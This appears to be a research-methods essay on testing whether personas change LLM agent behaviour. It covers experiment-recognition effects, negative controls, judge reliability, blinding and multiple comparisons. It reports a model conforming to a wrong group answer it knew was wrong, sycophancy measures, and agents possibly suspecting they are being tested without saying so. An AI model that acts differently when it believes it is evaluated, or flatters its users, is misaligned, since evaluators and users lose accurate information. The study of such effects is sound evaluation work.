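A model can also infer things about its own situation, such as which experiment it is in. Its training data describe famous psychology experiments and their results, so it may produce the expected behaviour without having the tendency the experiment is meant to reveal.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested this with five classic experiments. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. The content was either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. The agent had no persona, an agreeable one or a disagreeable one. Each combination was run with twenty random seeds. The seeds determined which questions were asked and in what order, but did not control token sampling.

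The table shows the results without a persona for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Outcome | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: agrees with a group that is plainly wrong | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Anchoring: influence of an arbitrary number on an estimate (0 = none, 1 = full) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing: difference in sure choices between gain and loss wording | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
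| Sunk cost: extra willingness to continue after past spending | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal to divide points between two arbitrary groups | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% |

Naming the experiment produced conformity and framing effects that were absent or close to zero without the name. In some replies the model stated the correct line length and then gave the group's answer anyway. Anchoring depended instead on the question. The model ignored the arbitrary number when it knew the answer and adopted it when asked about invented quantities, which may be sensible when the prompt offers no other information.

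The conformity result is so large that it doesn't matter how the observations are counted. Even if the 120 answers behind each percentage amounted to only 20 independent ones, an observed rate of zero would rule out a true rate above 14% (the writer's calculation). But the result does not hold for all models. Without a persona, two Llama models conformed in less than 1% of cases whether or not the prompt named the experiment. For effects other than conformity, Bose tested only gpt-oss-120B.

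Adding a persona changed the results again. When the prompt named the experiment and included the agreeable persona, the larger Llama model conformed in 46.2% of textbook cases but only 3.8% of invented ones, as one would expect if it remembered the famous version. The disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models and reversed the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B when the prompt named the experiment. Either persona reduced refusals in the named textbook version from 23.8% to about 2%. Refusals also affect the rest of that experiment, because the researcher can measure favouritism only in the remaining replies, and the share of replies lost differs between conditions.

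Bose treats these as effects of the personas' wording rather than of agreeableness. The disagreeable persona describes someone "comfortable disagreeing with others", which comes close to an instruction not to conform. The agreeable one values group harmony. A test of the trait would need a persona that describes agreeable behaviour in other situations without mentioning agreement or groups.

These results show how a model behaves when the prompt names the experiment, not whether it would recognise the experiment unaided. The unnamed textbook version kept the unanimous wrong majority but produced no conformity, so the familiar setup alone was not enough to trigger the effect. A further test could give a task the name of a different experiment. If the model then produced the effect associated with that name, this would indicate that it was following the label rather than the task.

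The conformity result also supports the objection to disclosure, because telling gpt-oss-120B which experiment it was in would have created the behaviour the experiment was supposed to measure.

If agents in one arm are more likely to recognize that they are in an experiment, this can also confound a persona comparison. For example, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents without SOUL.md a reduced system prompt, and an agent with less explanation for its situation might be more likely to suspect a test. Researchers can count the runs in each arm in which an agent mentions being in an experiment, but this may miss agents that reach that conclusion without writing it down.

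### Negative controls for a curiosity persona

The following controls are the writer's own untested proposal for comparing SOUL.md with a version that replaces its sentences on curiosity, boredom and exploration with neutral ones. A useful control must be something that curiosity should not affect but that would change if the model played a different character.

| Control | Why curiosity should not change it | What a shift could reveal |
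|---|---|---|
| The character's age, chosen from a list | Becoming more curious doesn't make anyone younger | The model plays a child in one arm |
| A choice between a bright and a dull cube of the same size, equally far away and both already familiar | Neither cube offers anything new | One character is bolder or livelier |
| The direction of a row of blocks, left to right or front to back | Both take the same effort and teach the agent nothing | The text affects choices that have no obvious link to the trait |
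| British or American spelling in a one-sentence description of the island | Curiosity has no connection with spelling | The model assumes a different nationality |
| Accuracy in placing one cube at given coordinates before the long run | The instruction leaves nothing to explore | One character is more careful or competent |

Many obvious measures of island behaviour would not work as controls. A curious agent might walk off the edge to see what happens, write longer notes or rest less, so a change in any of these could be part of the effect under study. Spelling works as a control only if both files are spelled the same way, because the model may copy their spelling. The accuracy test belongs at the start because a curious agent may get more practice with cubes over thirty hours.

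Because every agent in an arm starts with the same files, the first four controls need only short replies in new conversations. Each reply is an independent observation of how the model responds to that arm's starting text. Detecting a shift of 15 percentage points from an even split between two answers takes about 175 replies per arm, with 80% power at the 5% level. But with five independent controls, there would be a 23% chance that at least one appeared to shift by accident. Testing each at the 1% level reduces that chance to about 5% but requires about 260 replies per arm (the writer's own calculation).

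The researcher can repeat the questions after thirty hours, because the character may have changed during the run. By then each agent has its own notes, so all the answers from one run count as a single observation. The researcher should question a copy of the agent made from its files, because an agent that answered during the run might record that it is ten years old and act on that afterwards.

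If the stated age differs between the arms, the text probably affects more than curiosity, but the researcher can't tell from this how much of the difference in activities is due to age. The researcher could then repeat the experiment with a character of the same age in both arms. Given the results of Ren and colleagues, specifying an age is more likely to work than saying that age doesn't matter. Testing several ages would be better than testing one, since an effect found with a ten-year-old character might not appear with a sixty-year-old.

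The added age could also weaken the persona, as the definite preferences did for Qwen3-32B. The experiment therefore needs an outcome that curiosity should change, such as whether the agent examines an unfamiliar object it could ignore. If that outcome no longer differs between the arms, stable negative controls may only mean that the persona no longer affects the agent's behavior.

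## Scoring open-ended behaviour without favouring one cohort

A program can record which cube an agent chose or how it spelled a word. Measuring whether the agent explored, played or invented a game is harder, because someone must first reduce thirty hours of text and movement to a number. This requires a list of behaviours to look for, a scorer (a person or a model) to decide which of them occurred, and a rule for combining these decisions into one score per run. Each of these can produce a difference in scores between arms even if the agents behaved alike.

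### From a transcript to a number

Cloos and colleagues scored their runs in three ways. For the activity charts, Opus 4.7 read each agent's final memory files. For a set of timelines, it read the hourly transcripts and divided each hour into labelled spans. For the playfulness scores, the newer Claude Opus 5 picked out episodes and rated each from 0 to 100 on four signs of play.

Memory files contain the agent's own account, which can be wrong. Agent 10 recorded that it had juggled two blocks for ten cycles without dropping one. When it tried fifty, its program reported success after 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come back down. The agent realised it had been grabbing the blocks again right after letting go, and it cancelled the record. A scorer who read the notes before this correction would have credited the juggling. SOUL.md includes an instruction to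 stop hedging, so agents with the file might record doubtful successes more confidently and get more credit for the same behaviour.

For some activities, the agents' notes can be checked against the simulator's recordings. Eight of the thirteen agents noted that they had climbed the Spire, and the recorded positions confirm all eight climbs.

The timelines have a different weakness, because the judge has to merge any activity shorter than five minutes into a neighbouring one. An agent that tries ten things for three minutes each could therefore receive fewer labels than one that does three things for ten minutes each. A persona that gets bored easily might make an agent switch activities this often, and the rule would then hide part of the persona's effect.

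Because the playfulness score is a sum, it depends on how the judge divides play into episodes. One long game rated 80 adds 80 points, but the same game split into two episodes rated 60 each adds 120. The judge's instructions discourage such splits, but an agent that announces every variation as a new game might still have its games split more often.

### Outcomes that repeat the prompt

SOUL.md describes the agent as loving exploration. If agents with the file explore more, the simplest explanation is that they followed the text. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls this "instruction contamination". For example, a model that describes how a very conscientious person would organise a week mainly shows that it can follow an instruction.

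Following the instruction is still a real effect of the text, and it may be all a developer needs. A claim about a disposition requires more, because a disposition should also affect behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention. The outcomes on the island differ in how closely they repeat SOUL.md:

| Outcome | What SOUL.md says about it | What a higher score with the file would suggest |
|---|---|---|
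| Area of the island visited | The agent loves exploring | The agent followed the text |
| Number of different activities | The agent gets bored easily | Mostly the same |
| Games with self-made rules | Nothing | The persona affects more than it mentions |
| Returning to an old activity in a new form | Nothing, though boredom might discourage it | Stronger evidence of a disposition, since the text gives no direct reason to return |

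The comparison of the thirteen agents with the five was based on the range of activities, so even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret.

### How far personas move answers and actions

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared how personas change a model's answers about itself with how they change its choices. They gave twelve models an agreeable persona or a self-controlled one, each worded three ways, and had the models fill in standard personality questionnaires.

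They also measured one behaviour for each persona. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, they asked about a moral dilemma, repeated the question with an opposing opinion from the user, and recorded whether the model changed its answer. For risk-taking, they told the model that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them, then recorded how many of 32 cards it chose to turn over.

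Han and colleagues then used a regression to test how well each score predicts whether the model had the persona. A coefficient of b means a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of a persona by e^b. The last column is the writer's own calculation.

| Persona | Score | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
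| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-controlled | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-controlled | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.2 |

The persona showed clearly in the questionnaire answers but barely in behaviour. None of the risk-taking results was significant, and the sycophancy results ranged from no detectable effect to a small one with p below 0.001. The questionnaire and behavioural coefficients are not strictly comparable, because the questionnaire analysis used six traits at once and the behavioural analysis used a single score. A coefficient of 0.32 means a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation, which would take about 150 runs per arm to detect reliably (the writer's own calculation).

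*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, examined whether the questionnaires were too general. In people, too, broad personality traits correlate only at about 0.2 with specific behaviours. The researchers therefore also asked eleven models about the behaviour itself, for example whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game.

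When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, these specific answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. For broad traits, the highest average correlation on any of these tasks was 0.07. The correlation between answers and sycophancy fell sharply in separate conversations, so the models may have been trying to stay consistent with what they had just written. Personas made the answers more consistent across conversations but did not make behaviour match them.

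Personas can change behaviour. In Bose's experiments, the disagreeable persona eliminated conformity, but its text described someone comfortable with disagreeing. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites a study with a similar pattern, in which persona effects carried over from one story to another only when the descriptions used words that correspond to actions. If this holds generally, personas change behaviour most reliably when the prompt already describes the behaviour being measured, and such results are the weakest evidence of a disposition.

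### Checking that the persona took hold

The questionnaires in *The Personality Illusion* work well as a manipulation check, which tests whether the model adopted the persona. For SOUL.md, a researcher could ask copies of the agents in both arms how easily they get bored. If both arms gave the same answers, the agents probably hadn't adopted the persona in the file, and similar behaviour on the island would be weak evidence about the effect of personas. If the answers differed but the behaviour didn't, the file would have changed mainly how the agents describe themselves. Appendix C.4 of the Eko paper reports no such check, so its finding is consistent with both explanations.

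An agent that passes the check late in a run may no longer be acting in character. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), models played students with different degrees of ADHD. Models given a strong persona kept describing themselves consistently with it, but observers saw their behaviour drift from it in unscripted conversations.

Researchers should keep runs that fail the check in the main analysis, since dropping them, like dropping crashed runs, would change only one arm.

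### A list built on one cohort

Cloos and colleagues listed activities they saw in replays of Eko agents, then used that fixed list as a rubric. They acknowledge that a fixed list limits how much diversity the count can detect. They give the whole list in Appendix C but don't say which runs it came from. They introduce it alongside a replay from the main cohort, and the five runs without SOUL.md seem to have come later, so the list probably came mostly from agents with the file.

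Scoring agents against a list of activities drawn from one cohort can undercount what another cohort does. Suppose agents in each of two arms can choose from 20 activities, of which 12 are common to both arms and 8 occur only in that arm. If every agent takes up 10 of its 20 at random, all agents are equally versatile. But if the list contains only the first arm's activities, agents in that arm score 10 and agents in the second arm score 6 on average.

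In the Eko study, this bias would have worked against the five agents without the file, as would unequal cohort sizes. It could explain the lack of a clear difference only if the file does narrow the range of behaviour and the list hid this. The agents with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 might also have done things that a list based on Claude agents doesn't cover. However, the finding that the GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting and editing files doesn't depend on how well the list describes games and buildings.

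The timelines have a catch-all label for each category, such as "other sport". This avoids mislabelling a new game, but an agent that invents five new sports still gets only one extra label. Agent 12 made a different picture nearly every hour, and the timeline has only six labels for patterns on the ground. Two arms could therefore look the same even if one was more inventive.

To avoid favouring one cohort, a researcher can build the list of behaviour categories from equal numbers of pilot runs from each cohort, without knowing which cohort a run came from, and finalise it before the main runs start. If one cohort then has much more time scored as "other", the list fits that cohort less well. Measures such as distance walked or objects moved need no list, but they can't distinguish objects knocked over in a game of bowling from objects knocked over by accident.

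*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) derives traits from many recorded runs per model and looks for those that distinguish the models. A persona researcher could compare the two arms of a study in the same way, but would have to test the chosen traits on new runs, because a search for differences will always find some, even by chance.

### Errors of model judges

Reading 540 hourly transcripts would take a person weeks, so a model is an attractive scorer. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested how consistent such judges are by showing two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of answers, fifty times each, and asking which answer was better. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer shown in 21 of the 29 pairs (p = 0.024). The two models agreed on 76% of the pairs, and rewording the prompt changed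 the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so verdicts on clearer cases would probably vary less. Newer judges may also do better.

Random judging errors can hide a real difference between arms by shrinking it. If 60% of agents in one arm and 30% in the other go bowling, and the judge misclassifies one agent in ten in both arms, the measured rates will be 58% and 34%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. Repeating each judgement and taking the majority verdict helps. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 in 95% of cases on average.

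Running a judge repeatedly can't correct a mistake it makes every time. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a model judge marked passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities and sorted them into categories. Its repeated runs agreed on categories at 0.76 to 0.91, depending on the language. But its marks scored only 0.08 out of 1 for exact matches with human annotations of the Hausa stories, and 0.46 on a looser measure. The human annotators agreed with each other less than the judge agreed with itself, so some of the mismatch may come from inconsistency in the human annotations.

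Comparisons between conditions seem more robust than the scores themselves. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), two judges scored the same 2,070 runs without knowing which model or software had produced them. Their averages on one measure were 0.43 and 0.60, but they ranked the configurations almost identically. Three judges in *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) also put seven evaluation settings in the same order. This supports using judges to compare personas, as long as the same version of the same judge scores both arms. But judges can agree on a ranking because they share a bias, such as a preference for lively prose.

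Lin recommends refining the judge's prompt on one set of hand-coded texts and testing it on another. In a persona experiment, the second set should contain runs from both arms, and the researcher should report the judge's errors separately for each arm.

### Hiding the arm from the judge

A judge that can identify the agents with the curious persona may overrate their curiosity. Cloos and colleagues guarded against a similar bias when they compared Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The judge saw three runs at a time, one from each model, in random order and with model names removed. They instructed it not to guess identities and to accept only movements with a visible result as evidence of play. The agents' words could help it interpret an action but earned no points on their own.

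Seeing three runs together helps the judge apply the same standard to all of them, but a dull run may make the others look livelier. The judge's instructions warn against this. Cloos and colleagues also produced a separate catalogue of play episodes, for which the judge read each run alone and was told that finding no play was an acceptable result.

Removing names would not be enough to hide the persona from the judge. The phrase "holy shit", which SOUL.md suggests, appears in the transcripts of agents with the file. These agents are named Eko, and agent 9 spelled the name in cubes. If the transcript includes the files an agent reads at the start of a session, the judge may see SOUL.md word for word.

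The researcher can delete such passages or give the judge only a log of actions. A log hides the tone but also removes information. When agent 10 stood at four o'clock on its clock of blocks, only its words showed that it was pretending to be the hour hand. To measure the influence of tone, the researcher can rewrite the words of some runs in the style of the other arm, leave the actions unchanged, and score both versions. Any consistent difference between their scores must come from the wording or from errors in the rewriting.

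A researcher can also test the blinding by asking the judge which five of the eighteen runs lack SOUL.md. This should happen in a new conversation, so that the answer can't influence the scores. Simple accuracy on run-by-run guesses would be misleading, because a judge that always guessed "with SOUL.md" would be right on thirteen of the eighteen runs, or 72%. A judge picking five runs at random would get at least three right 10% of the time and at least four right 0.8% of the time (the writer's own calculation), so four correct picks would be strong evidence that the judge can recognise the arms.

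Correct guesses don't always mean that the blinding failed, since the judge may have noticed a real difference in behaviour. If the judge can no longer guess correctly after the researcher removes names, swearing and quotations, those details probably revealed the arm. In such a small study, poor guesses are only weak evidence that the blinding worked.

### One significant result out of twenty

A transcript offers many outcomes to compare, and some will differ by chance. If a researcher tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and the persona has no effect, the chance of at least one significant result is

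1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The Eko charts have twenty activities. With so few runs, Fisher's exact test at the 0.05 threshold gives false positives less than 5% of the time. If nine of the eighteen agents took up an activity, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if all five or none of the five did, which happens by chance 2.9% of the time. Twenty such activities, if independent, would still produce at least one false positive 45% of the time (the writer's own calculation). The real activities overlap (for example, every tall tower is also a tower), so the actual figure would be lower.

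The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 outcomes needs a p-value below 0.0025. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one test fewer, and so on until one fails. With four outcomes and p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two outcomes pass and the third fails, whereas only the first would pass under Bonferroni.

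Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of runs a small experiment needs. At a threshold of 0.0025, detecting an effect of one standard deviation takes about 30 runs per arm instead of 16. With five runs per arm, a permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.008, so even the largest difference couldn't meet that threshold (the writer's own calculation).

It is therefore better to choose one primary outcome and preregister it, which means publicly recording the plan before the runs begin. The plan has to cover scoring too, because the five-minute rule, the version of the judge and whether ratings are added or averaged can all change the result. Lin suggests registering the development of the measure first and then the experiment. A researcher could use pilot runs to build the list of activities, then finalize it before registering the comparison.

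Lin allows a small set of primary outcomes if the researcher applies a correction such as Holm's, and asks researchers to label everything else "exploratory". For a limited set of exploratory tests, the researcher can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. For an open-ended search, Lin recommends giving estimates and confidence intervals without claiming significance. The report should also mention outcomes and prompts that the researcher tried and abandoned.

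### Watching before measuring

Preregistration requires some idea of what to measure, and nobody knew what an agent would do for thirty hours without a task. Cloos and colleagues took their approach from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, where researchers often watch an unfamiliar species before deciding what to count.

By watching the agents, the researchers discovered at least one behaviour they would not have put on a list beforehand. Several agents found that a block flies much higher if they throw it in mid-jump. The researchers didn't know this was possible because Codex, which wrote the simulator's code, had added a rule they hadn't asked for: thrown objects inherit part of the thrower's velocity.

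Open-ended observation can establish that a behaviour occurs, even from a single well-documented case. It can also show how differently identical agents develop and suggest what to measure next. But if a researcher first notices in a set of runs that a behaviour seems more common in one arm, those runs can't also establish the difference. For example, if the replays give the impression that agents without SOUL.md rest more, that would need to be tested on new runs.
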